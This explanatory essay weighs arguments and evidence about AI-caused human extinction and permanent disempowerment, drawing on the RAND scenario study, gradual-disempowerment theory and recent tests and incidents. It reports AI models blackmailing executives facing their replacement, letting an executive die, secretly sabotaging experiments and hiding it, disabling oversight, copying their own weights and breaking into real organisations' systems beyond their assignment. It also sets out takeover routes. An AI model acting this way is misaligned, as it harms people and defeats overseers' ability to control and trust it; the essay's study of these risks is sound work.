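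The probability of an existential catastrophe from AI can be much higher than the probability that everyone dies, because an AI takeover might not kill everyone. Multiplying Carlsmith's original 5.4% for disempowerment by Greenblatt's 25% for extinction if AI takes over gives a chance of extinction of about 1.4%. This product is only an illustration, because the two define their terms differently.

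### The objection that nobody could disprove it

Khlaaf's objection that scientific claims must be open to disproof applies to some versions of the warning more than others. If everyone is alive in 2036, that won't refute Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, just as a dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 10% chance of rain. The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is easier to refute, since a single superintelligence that left people alive would do it. But the only direct test is to build one, which would kill everyone if the claim is true.

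The claim that advanced AI would kill everyone cannot be tested safely, but it could still be true. Researchers can study parts of it, such as whether training produces the goals that developers intended and whether systems resist being switched off. They study the effects of a full nuclear war in the same way, by examining how smoke spreads and how crops respond to cold.

Khlaaf's objection has more force when every possible result seems to support the warning. If a badly behaved model shows that alignment has failed, and a well-behaved one shows that it is hiding its real goals, then no experiment could count against the theory. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique of the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*; 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists it among the main replies. Stating in advance what deception would require avoids this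 problem. Researchers can look for each of the conditions Carlsmith notes: a system would have to care about being deployed, gain enough from deployment to make the pretence worthwhile, and escape detection by people looking for it.

Torres makes a related objection in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023). When critics ask how an AI could kill people even in Antarctica and the Amazon, some of those who expect doom answer that its technology would look like magic to us, as GPS would to a Neanderthal. Torres replies that once we allow magic, any outcome is possible: "Maybe the AGI magically destroys us", but maybe it doesn't. If a superintelligence's methods are beyond human understanding, its motives may be as well, yet people who make this argument use ordinary human reasoning to work out what it would want. This is a good objection to certainty about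 doom, but it doesn't show that we are safe, because we can't rely on a mind we don't understand to be harmless.

### Why a simple model may not help

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A hospital rewarded for short waiting lists, for example, may stop putting patients on the list. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate an extreme version of the law, which holds that pursuing virtually any specified goal to the limit would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true. Instead, they ask what a simplified mathematical model would need to contain to help evaluate the claim, since scientists often study such models when they can't run an experiment.

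They explain their method with an example in which Alice points a rocket at the Moon and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. Alice and Bob can't use a model in which the Moon stands still to check whether he is right, however exact its mathematics. Similarly, each part of the argument for extinction rules out models that omit something that part depends on.

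| Part of the argument | What a model must include | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values exactly | "Human", "happy" and "harm" must not be basic building blocks | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| A badly specified goal gives an AI reasons to take things apart | Nearly everything can be altered or dismantled | A virtual conference venue full of inert furniture |
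| Enough disruption kills everyone | Some outcome represents human extinction | A racing game in which the worst event is a crashed boat |
| A powerful AI gets round restrictions | At least one way round them, such as copying itself or using other agents | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

Another of their examples illustrates the last row. People draw a chalk circle around a robot and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone outside to carry out its plans, build a second robot that wasn't given the order, or rub out the chalk. It could also manipulate people in a way nobody had thought of.

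To prove anything, researchers would also have to find the AI's best strategy in the model and show that it was the best. They can do this for some forms of poker but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model rich enough to be informative would be too complicated to solve. Experimenting with ever more powerful AI instead would increase the risk under study, if the risk is real. They conclude that extinction by AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods.

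This is only a suspicion, because nobody has proved that a suitable model can't exist. If it is correct, it counts against reassuring models as much as alarming ones. We can learn very little about our world from a proof that an AI behaves safely in a world where nothing can be dismantled. Even a proof of the extreme law would not settle the practical question, because the law concerns unlimited optimisation, which real systems may never approach.

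### What theory can establish without a test

Theory can rule out bad arguments. A chess program can be designed to get better at losing, which is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. We also wouldn't necessarily be safe if superintelligence were impossible. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of AI systems, each only about as clever as a person, control much of the economy and many weapons. A conflict with them could be disastrous.

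People can also use theory to work out what their existing beliefs imply. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that humanity will survive because a technical barrier or a ban prevents extremely powerful AI, which leaves a 20% chance that it arrives. To keep their probability of doom below 5%, they must believe that, if it does arrive, alignment or oversight has a more than 75% chance of saving humanity. They may have good reasons to believe this, but those reasons have to come from outside the calculation.

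Finally, theorists can break the question into smaller ones. Kovarik and colleagues think some parts may be simple enough to model on their own, even if the whole is not. For instance, a researcher could study when a trained system acquires open-ended goals without modeling human extinction. The answer would bear directly on Soares's argument, which depends on such goals, but would do little to answer Greenblatt's question of whether the AI would spare us.

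## Scenario studies of extinction and of lasting loss of power

An AI with a reason to get rid of people would still need a way to do it. Researchers who write scenario studies describe a possible course of events step by step, then check each step against what scientists know about weapons, disease, climate and institutions. Whether or not they find a step that looks impossible, they can't turn the result into a probability, because nobody can count the courses of events they didn't think of.

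### The RAND study

RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count disasters that left survivors.

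The RAND team began with nuclear war. Nine countries together hold about 12,000 warheads, and the team supposed that an AI somehow launched them all. They concluded that some people would probably survive, because humans are too numerous and widely spread for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Fires in the most flammable places would also produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. This is only mildly reassuring, since a smaller disaster than that one could still kill everyone. The team nevertheless reported "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, in a passage that appears in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

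They were less confident about disease. They thought it was probably possible to design pathogens that would kill nearly everyone they reached, and that an AI could spread them around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so an AI would have to find them and kill them in some other way. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but could not rule it out.

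In the last scenario, an AI secretly arranges the manufacture of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and releases enough of them to make the whole planet too hot for people. Even if an AI made ordinary climate change worse, some places would remain habitable, perhaps near the poles, but these gases might leave none. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

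The hypothesis survived largely because it contains the word "conclusively". Hardly anything about a future technology is conclusive. Suppose the team had started from the opposite hypothesis, that nobody can conclusively rule out AI as an extinction threat. It would have survived the same three scenarios. Their practical finding is more informative: none of the three would plausibly end in extinction unless someone or something was trying to cause it, and even then the attempt would be immensely difficult. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

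- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. But he opposes stopping AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He instead favors reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and funding research on AI safety. The scenarios aren't enough to decide whether to stop AI development, which also depends on how large the benefits are and whether people could have most of them later.

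The first item on his list, an objective to cause extinction, is necessary only for the kinds of scenario that the RAND team examined. Sailors and the animals they brought to Mauritius wiped out the dodo without anyone intending it. Greenblatt's most likely route to extinction, runaway industrial expansion, doesn't require that objective either, and it is not among RAND's three scenarios.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, includes a speaker who objects that the Earth has too little energy and material for runaway expansion, and that a system that destroyed its surroundings would destroy itself. But the Earth's surface receives roughly as much energy from sunlight in two hours as people use in a year, and machines don't need crops or breathable air, so they might do well in surroundings that would kill us.

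The fourth item is a better reason for doubt, at least for now. Another argument in *Why They Disagree* is that superintelligence will probably arrive before machines can sustain themselves without human infrastructure. If civilisation then collapsed, the AI would stop working and some humans would outlive it. RAND's team likewise thought that the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. Even if this dependence prevented extinction, billions could still die, because an AI might misjudge how much it needed us. The dependence will also weaken as robots become able to run power stations and repair one another.

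### How many survivors would be enough

Extinction requires a death rate far higher than any in recorded history. The table starts from a world population of eight billion.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9995% | 40,000 |
| 99.999998% | 160 |

Vermeer uses the figure of 99.99% to show how hard extinction would be. A disease that deadly would leave a city's worth of people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The last two rows roughly match the highest and lowest estimates of the minimum viable population that Torres mentions, 40,000 and 150. The estimates differ so much partly because biologists have to choose how long a population must last and how certain its survival must be. A group that would probably survive the next century may be too small to survive the next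 ten thousand years, because inbreeding, a failed harvest or a run of births of one sex could wipe it out in that time.

A small group can found a lasting population. Fewer than thirty people, mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and Tahitians, settled on Pitcairn Island in 1790, and some of their descendants still live there. But Pitcairn had fertile soil and a mild climate, and within twenty years it had visits from ships, which survivors of a global catastrophe could not count on.

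The distribution of survivors matters as much as their number. If a disease spared one person in 10,000 at random, a city of a million would have a hundred survivors, while most villages would have none. Spread evenly over the land outside Antarctica, 800,000 people would each have about 170 square kilometres to themselves. Many would never meet anyone with whom they could have children, so the species could die out even if it started with twenty times the highest estimate of the number needed to survive. If people survived because they were isolated, however, whole communities would be left, with families, food and the skills to live where they were. These survivors, the kind RAND's team had in mind, would have much better prospects.

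Survivors would also need enough food and clean water, and no return of the original danger. If 800,000 people met these conditions and grew in number by 1% a year, they would take about 900 years to reach eight billion again. For much of that time they would be easier to destroy than we are. RAND's team noted that a smaller, poorer population would cope less well with the next natural catastrophe, so extinction could still follow after a viable group had survived the first disaster. The team also noted that an attacker might combine several methods, so that one killed people another had missed.

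### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that warns the public about such dangers, thinks RAND's team looked for the wrong thing. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the group objects that nobody has given a reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate. Its main criticism is that those who seize power seldom begin by killing everyone they want to rule, and instead show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. After that, an AI that wanted people dead could kill them by any means and take as long as it liked.

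The group's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers attacked Rotterdam. By the group's count, the bombing killed 1,150 people, about 0.013% of the country's population of nine million.

The figure leaves out more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the five days of fighting, but the total is still below 0.05% with them included. The example therefore supports the claim that conquest can require very few deaths. It also shows, more grimly than the group mentions, that control makes killing much easier. Dutch officials registered the country's Jews on German orders, and the occupiers then murdered about 100,000 of them, roughly three-quarters. A persecutor with a population register has a much easier task than RAND's imagined AI, which has to search for hidden communities while society collapses.

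The comparison is weaker on how an AI would gain control. The Germans already had an army in the country and aircraft over its cities, and their threat to bomb Utrecht next was clearly credible. An AI would first need some equivalent way to threaten people, and the example doesn't show how it could get one. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or steal money and use it to hire people. Either is conceivable, but the group doesn't explain in detail how this would lead to control of the whole world. The Dutch commander also surrendered to save lives. People would not have that reason to surrender if they knew the AI would kill everyone anyway, so an AI that planned to do so would have to hide its intention.

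On the other hand, the German occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because outside armies defeated Germany. If an AI controlled every country, there would be no outside army left to defeat it, so the Dutch example may understate the danger in this respect.

A reader of the article complained that the Observatory had changed the subject, since losing control of the world would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another and has no need to hurry. This seems right, and it bears on two of the obstacles RAND's team found, because an AI in control could take decades to look for isolated groups and could make people maintain its machines until robots can do it. But the Observatory concedes that its argument is speculative and that calculations could neither prove nor disprove it.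 Another reader asked for a concrete example and did not get a detailed one.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines "loss of control" as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals at odds with our interests, "which likely results in human extinction". This wording makes it easy to treat loss of control and extinction as a single event. Greenblatt considered extinction separately and put its chance after a takeover at about 25%, which few people would call likely. Whether extinction would follow a takeover depends on whether an AI in control would want to kill people, which can't be settled by definition.

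### Comparison with other hazards

Other threats to humanity give a sense of how rare complete extinction would be, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the research on each.

| Hazard | How likely or frequent | Could it kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | About 1 in 120,000 this century for one wider than a kilometre | Perhaps, if it were ten kilometres wide, though some researchers expect survivors even then |
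| Volcanic supereruption | Once every 60,000 to 6 million years for the largest kind | Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could |
| Climate change | Already under way | The direct risk appears very low, but researchers have hardly studied the worst cases |
| Natural pandemic | Frequent, though rarely severe worldwide | Very unlikely as the main cause |
| Engineered pandemic | Estimates of extinction range from "extremely low" to 1 in 30 this century | Possibly, most plausibly in combination with something else |
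| Nuclear war | No agreed figure | Unlikely directly, though one model has more than five billion deaths after a war between Russia and the United States |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | Experts disagree widely | Possibly, if such systems can exist and people can't control them |

The 1 in 30 figure comes from Ord's book, where it is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction. In most of the other entries, the hazard could kill an enormous number of people but would leave some alive unless another disaster killed them. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war, for example, would badly damage humanity's ability to respond to other threats. AI might be dangerous indirectly too, by making wars more destructive or speeding up dangerous research. But he regards loss of control over a superhuman system as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction.

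Natural hazards also have a long record. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping humans out in any given year. They based it on the survival of the genus *Homo*, which is roughly two million years old. If the yearly risk had been exactly 1 in 870,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been (1 − 1/870,000)<sup>2,000,000</sup>, or about 10%. If the risk had been much higher, our survival would have required extraordinary luck. Over a century, the bound comes to about 1 in 8,700.

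Neanderthals also belonged to the genus, and they died out. The record of the genus therefore shows how rarely natural causes kill off every kind of human, and the risk to any one species can be higher. *Homo sapiens* has lasted some 300,000 years. The same reasoning applied to that shorter record gives an upper bound on its natural extinction risk of about 1 in 130,000 a year, or 1 in 1,300 a century.

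Neither number puts an upper limit on the risk from AI, because AI was not one of the hazards in those years. The bound may no longer hold even for natural hazards, because, as the risk researcher Seth Baum cautions, it doesn't account for how old dangers might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. An eruption like those that hunter-gatherers survived by moving elsewhere could do more harm to people who depend on global harvests and power grids.

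### How people could lose power without an attack

Unlike the scenarios so far, some have no single moment at which something terrible happens. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years unless people change course, and thinks humanity could then lose all power and die out quickly or gradually. The best-known account of the gradual route is *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit and colleagues.

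They start by asking why large institutions serve people. Votes and laws are part of the reason, but institutions also need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a culture needs people to pass it on. This gives people bargaining power, because they can strike, move their money, refuse to fight or stop listening. If AI could fill all these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer need people's cooperation, and people would have less power to enforce their formal rights.

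A firm that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that doesn't. As wages become a smaller share of total income, investors have less reason to care what ordinary people want to buy, and more of the economy serves machines and the few people who own them. This can happen even if no manager wants it, because those who refuse to replace their staff lose business to competitors.

Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, an idea, song or custom has spread only if people found it appealing enough to repeat, which kept culture roughly connected to human life. AI systems can write, recommend and reply to one another without any person finding the material appealing. Ideas that are bad for people could then spread because they hold attention or suit the AI systems that pass them on. People who spent most of their time talking with AI companions would also struggle to notice the change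 or organise against it.

A state that taxed AI companies rather than wages would depend less on its citizens. If it also automated its police and offices, it would no longer need citizens to obey orders as its employees. Rulers have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. Countries that live on oil revenue give some idea of the danger, since many of their governments collect little tax from citizens and allow them little say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, so this outcome is not inevitable.

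Kulveit and colleagues think the three changes would strengthen one another. Rich AI companies could influence politicians, new laws could favour further automation, and a culture shaped by AI could make both seem natural. People usually use one of these institutions to correct another, as when voters make a government restrain a company, but this fails if people are losing influence over all of them at once.

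The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related contrast between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an overt catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption build up and interact until a shock that society would once have survived triggers an irreversible collapse. The route that Kulveit and colleagues describe may have no such trigger and need not involve a collapse. People could lose their last real chance to change course while the economy is growing strongly.

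One reply is that people could keep their power after losing their jobs if everyone owned a share of the AI economy. Pensioners are a good example, since they do no paid work yet have incomes, vote in large numbers and get a great deal of attention from politicians. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and who staff the courts that enforce pension rights. It is much less certain that ownership would protect people when nobody's work was needed. Most people also own few shares today, so someone would have to arrange wider ownership before people lost the bargaining power to demand it.

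Another reply is that people could ask their own AI systems for help. An honest adviser cleverer than any politician could warn its user that a policy would leave citizens powerless, and could help millions of them act together. This would remove part of the problem, especially the risk that nobody notices, but competition would remain. Every company's adviser might correctly tell it that the country would be better off with less automation, but that the company would go bankrupt if it alone held back. People would need binding agreements, which the advisers could help draft but could not make governments sign.

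A change that takes thirty years leaves time for elections, court cases and second thoughts, which a sudden takeover would not. Democracies have used such time before, for instance to limit working hours and break up monopolies. But workers and voters had a good deal of power when they won those reforms, and here they would be losing it. Reform therefore gets harder the longer people wait, though it doesn't follow that they would wait too long.

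### When a loss of power becomes permanent

Handing work to machines is often just a welcome change. It would end humanity, in the sense of permanently disempowering people, only if they couldn't reverse it. For Sienicki and Sienicki, people keep power as long as they can still, through suitable institutions, set the important aims, challenge decisions and change the rules. They don't have to supervise every action or understand every part of a system. For example, airline passengers don't fly the plane, and few could, but a regulator can ground the whole fleet.

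A legal right to reverse a decision may be of little use in practice. Suppose a parliament can legally switch off the AI that manages a country's food supply, but nobody else knows how to do the job and millions would starve within a month. If the parliament could have people trained and the old system restored over five years, the arrangement would be reversible, though with great difficulty. If the AI could prevent the training, or a rival would conquer the country in the meantime, it might not be reversible at all.

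Permanence is also hard for people living through a loss to recognise. A Dutch citizen in 1942 could reasonably have feared that the occupation would last for ever, but it ended three years later. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither a failure to recover by a particular date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what would keep people from undoing it. Checking beforehand whether a change can be reversed is much easier. A government could, for example, run a tax office without its AI for a week and see what failed.

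Consent at the start doesn't guarantee that people will keep a say. A generation might vote freely, by a large majority, to let AI systems rule forever. Their grandchildren would then have no say, however comfortable they were. If the grandchildren could reverse the decision by voting, the arrangement would be a transformation rather than a lasting loss of power.

Humanity has influence over the future to lose, even though one could reasonably object that most people have never had much. A medieval peasant could not change the course of history, but other humans could. Peasants sometimes revolted, lords needed their labour, and over several centuries their descendants won the vote. Still, a forecast of disempowerment should specify whose influence it means. If a few hundred people used obedient AI to rule everyone else for good, humanity as a whole would arguably have kept its influence while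 nearly every human had lost theirs.

### Why evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path

Sienicki and Sienicki use what they call a pathway-and-barrier approach, asking what could cause or prevent each step from an AI-related hazard to a permanent outcome. Their preprint contains no experiments and no estimate of the risk, but it is useful for showing which parts of an argument are missing.

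*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models sudden loss of control in just three boxes: a superintelligent AI exists, it creates biological weapons and builds drones, and humanity is extinct. The arrow between the last two boxes stands in for nearly everything that RAND's team found difficult, including the isolated communities and the need to keep machines running after society has collapsed. According to the paper, people who discuss sudden loss of control tend to put less effort into concrete scenarios because they focus on preventing such a system from being built or on aligning it. That is a sensible priority for prevention, but without concrete scenarios the claim of extinction remains largely unexamined.

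Sienicki and Sienicki also express this as a formula. The chance of a permanent disaster that comes through a catastrophe is the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity then suffers extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe and an 80% chance that humanity would come through it without any of the three. The chance of permanent disaster by this route is then 10% × 20%, or 2%. The slow route needs no catastrophe, so its chance must be added separately. If that chance is 3%, the total is 5%, and extinction may be only a small part of it.

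Someone who learned that AI systems had become better at causing accidents might raise the 10%, but would have no reason yet to change the 80%, which depends on factors like food stores, remote settlements and whether an AI would hunt for survivors. A vaccine that worked against many diseases might raise the 80% without making an attack less likely. The two numbers can still be linked, since a government too disorganised to prevent a disaster would probably be bad at recovering from one.

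Reassuring evidence needs the same care. Making one step impossible would block the paths that pass through it, but other paths might remain. RAND's doubts about nuclear war, for instance, don't reduce the risk of a slow loss of power. Its four requirements describe an AI acting alone, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system with little autonomy could still help human attackers, and the AI would then need no goal of its own. The attackers would have to reach every survivor themselves, though, probably with fewer abilities than a superintelligence.

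The paper describes the overall danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to control them, though it notes that the two have no common scale, so one can't be subtracted from the other. A widening gap may still be safe if the controls began with a large margin, and a constant gap may already be too wide. Laboratory results therefore need interpretation. A trial of whether AI helps people with biology laboratory work can provide evidence about an early step on one path, but not about whether the authorities would contain an outbreak or whether anyone would survive it.

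## What tests and incidents with existing AI systems show

As the New Scientist article *Facing AI extinction* (2023) put it, "no safe experiment can definitively tell us" whether an AI system would kill everyone. Tests and incidents can only support or weaken individual steps in an argument that AI could cause extinction, such as the claim that a model would act against its instructions or could help an amateur do laboratory work.

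It also matters whether a test measures what a system can do or what it tends to do, which Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) call capability and propensity in *Lessons from a Chimp*. The danger is greatest when a system has both, since a model might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing how, or know how but never try unless told to.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known test of propensity is Anthropic's agentic misalignment study of June 2025, in which "agentic" means that the models could take actions, such as sending emails, as well as answer questions. Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model working for an invented company read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the person behind the decision was having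 an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

In a more extreme scenario, a model could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of the models would do this when they both faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans.

Anthropic called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". Its researchers deliberately made the models choose between failing and causing harm, whereas real work usually offers other options, such as raising the problem with someone. The tests show how models can misbehave, but we can't use the blackmail rates to estimate how often an AI office assistant would blackmail anyone.

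Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticised this kind of research a month later. They compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took such moments as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim may have learned only that making lots of signs brought food.

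Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They ask researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions, and avoid language that assumes a human-like mind. In one experiment they describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then gave it a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. A model that disabled it might just have been following that instruction. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that AI systems can't scheme, and they make these criticisms because they take the danger seriously.

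Anthropic's study is harder to dismiss as anecdotal because its researchers counted outcomes across many models. But the models may have been continuing a story, since the scenario put an affair alongside the model's planned replacement, as a thriller might. The victim would receive the threatening email either way, but the explanation matters for predictions about takeover, because a system that plays a villain in one story may have no lasting goal to pursue elsewhere.

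*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new simulations with more recent models. In one, the model was a research assistant at an AI company and objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though most sometimes interfered openly.

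Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenario to particular models. They also can't be sure that a model behaves the same way outside a simulation. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but these are too few runs to show whether recognizing a possible test affected its behavior. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Newer models may have lost the tendency to blackmail, or they may only behave well in scenarios of that type.

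Lynch and colleagues also mention a case that no researcher designed. A volunteer who helps maintain a widely used software library rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This is much less serious than murder, but it partly rebuts the objection that such behaviour occurs only in fictional companies.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

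AI might also contribute to mass death by helping people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested one part of this. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

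The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. But nine successes are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

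The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with no benefit. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because they planned the analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

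The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, even though similar models outperform experts on some written tests. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, organised teams or newer models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

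Making a pathogen is also only part of an attack. In Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a reporter named Aisha argues that practical obstacles have done more to prevent biological attacks than the difficulty of inventing new viruses. She cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sprayed botulism and anthrax around central Tokyo but failed to kill large numbers of people. If she is right, better laboratory advice would remove only one of several obstacles. A capable enough AI might help with the others too, but the trial didn't test that.

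### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

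METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

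The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, as The Next Web reported in September 2026. The newer model may have completed more attacks because it was better at finishing them, not because it was more inclined to attack.

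These incidents are stronger evidence than the blackmail study that AI agents will exceed their instructions, because the break-ins affected real companies and no researcher had written a scenario that called for them. They also show that isolation can fail because of ordinary human error. But an agent that breaks into a computer to do well in a test may have no goals after the test ends.

### Which steps have evidence

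*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published a few months before these incidents, gives a broad assessment of loss of control. It drew on advice from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require three conditions: the systems are capable enough to undermine control, they tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity.

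They found early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". AI agents failed on long tasks, lost track of their progress and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing identity checks to rent computers. In one laboratory study, researchers told a model that certain files were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and the model copied them to new servers. But a system would have to combine several such abilities over a long period in the real world to cause a loss of control.

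Part of this assessment now looks dated. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models that showed such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or were caught. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face got in, and OpenAI didn't trace the attack to them until a week later. The main judgement still stands, because no reported incident meets Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control. They say there is too little evidence to tell whether today's behaviour would develop into it.

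| Step in an argument for extinction | What people have observed | What they have not observed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents have broken into the systems of real organisations | A superintelligence |
| Unintended goals | An agent trained to collect a coin kept going to the coin's old position after researchers moved it (Bengio and colleagues) | A lasting, open-ended goal that conflicts with human survival |
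| Unauthorised action | Blackmail and sabotage in simulations, and break-ins outside them | An attempt to gain lasting control over people |
| Physical means | Mid-2025 models gave novices no clear advantage in completing the main laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | An AI able to obtain or build weapons that could kill billions |
| Failure of intervention | Isolation failed, and OpenAI was slow to identify its own agents | An AI that people tried to stop and could not |
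| No survivors | Nothing | A catastrophe that kills everyone, which no test could safely reproduce |

The number of rows with some evidence doesn't measure how close AI is to killing everyone. Some steps may be far harder than others, and evidence for a step doesn't mean that AI has completed it. For example, the agent that looked for the coin in the wrong place had an unintended goal, but a harmless one.

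### The exchange in MIT Technology Review

In September 2026, two MIT Technology Review journalists answered readers' questions about whether AI could kill everyone. The Japanese version, *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか*, opens with a reader who asks, "Am I going to die?" Grace Huckins replies that AI could well cause an individual's death, since AI-equipped drones already kill people in Ukraine. She thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone, but she takes the possibility seriously because, in recent years, the people who warn of it have been uncomfortably accurate about what AI would be able to do and how hard it would be to make it behave as intended.

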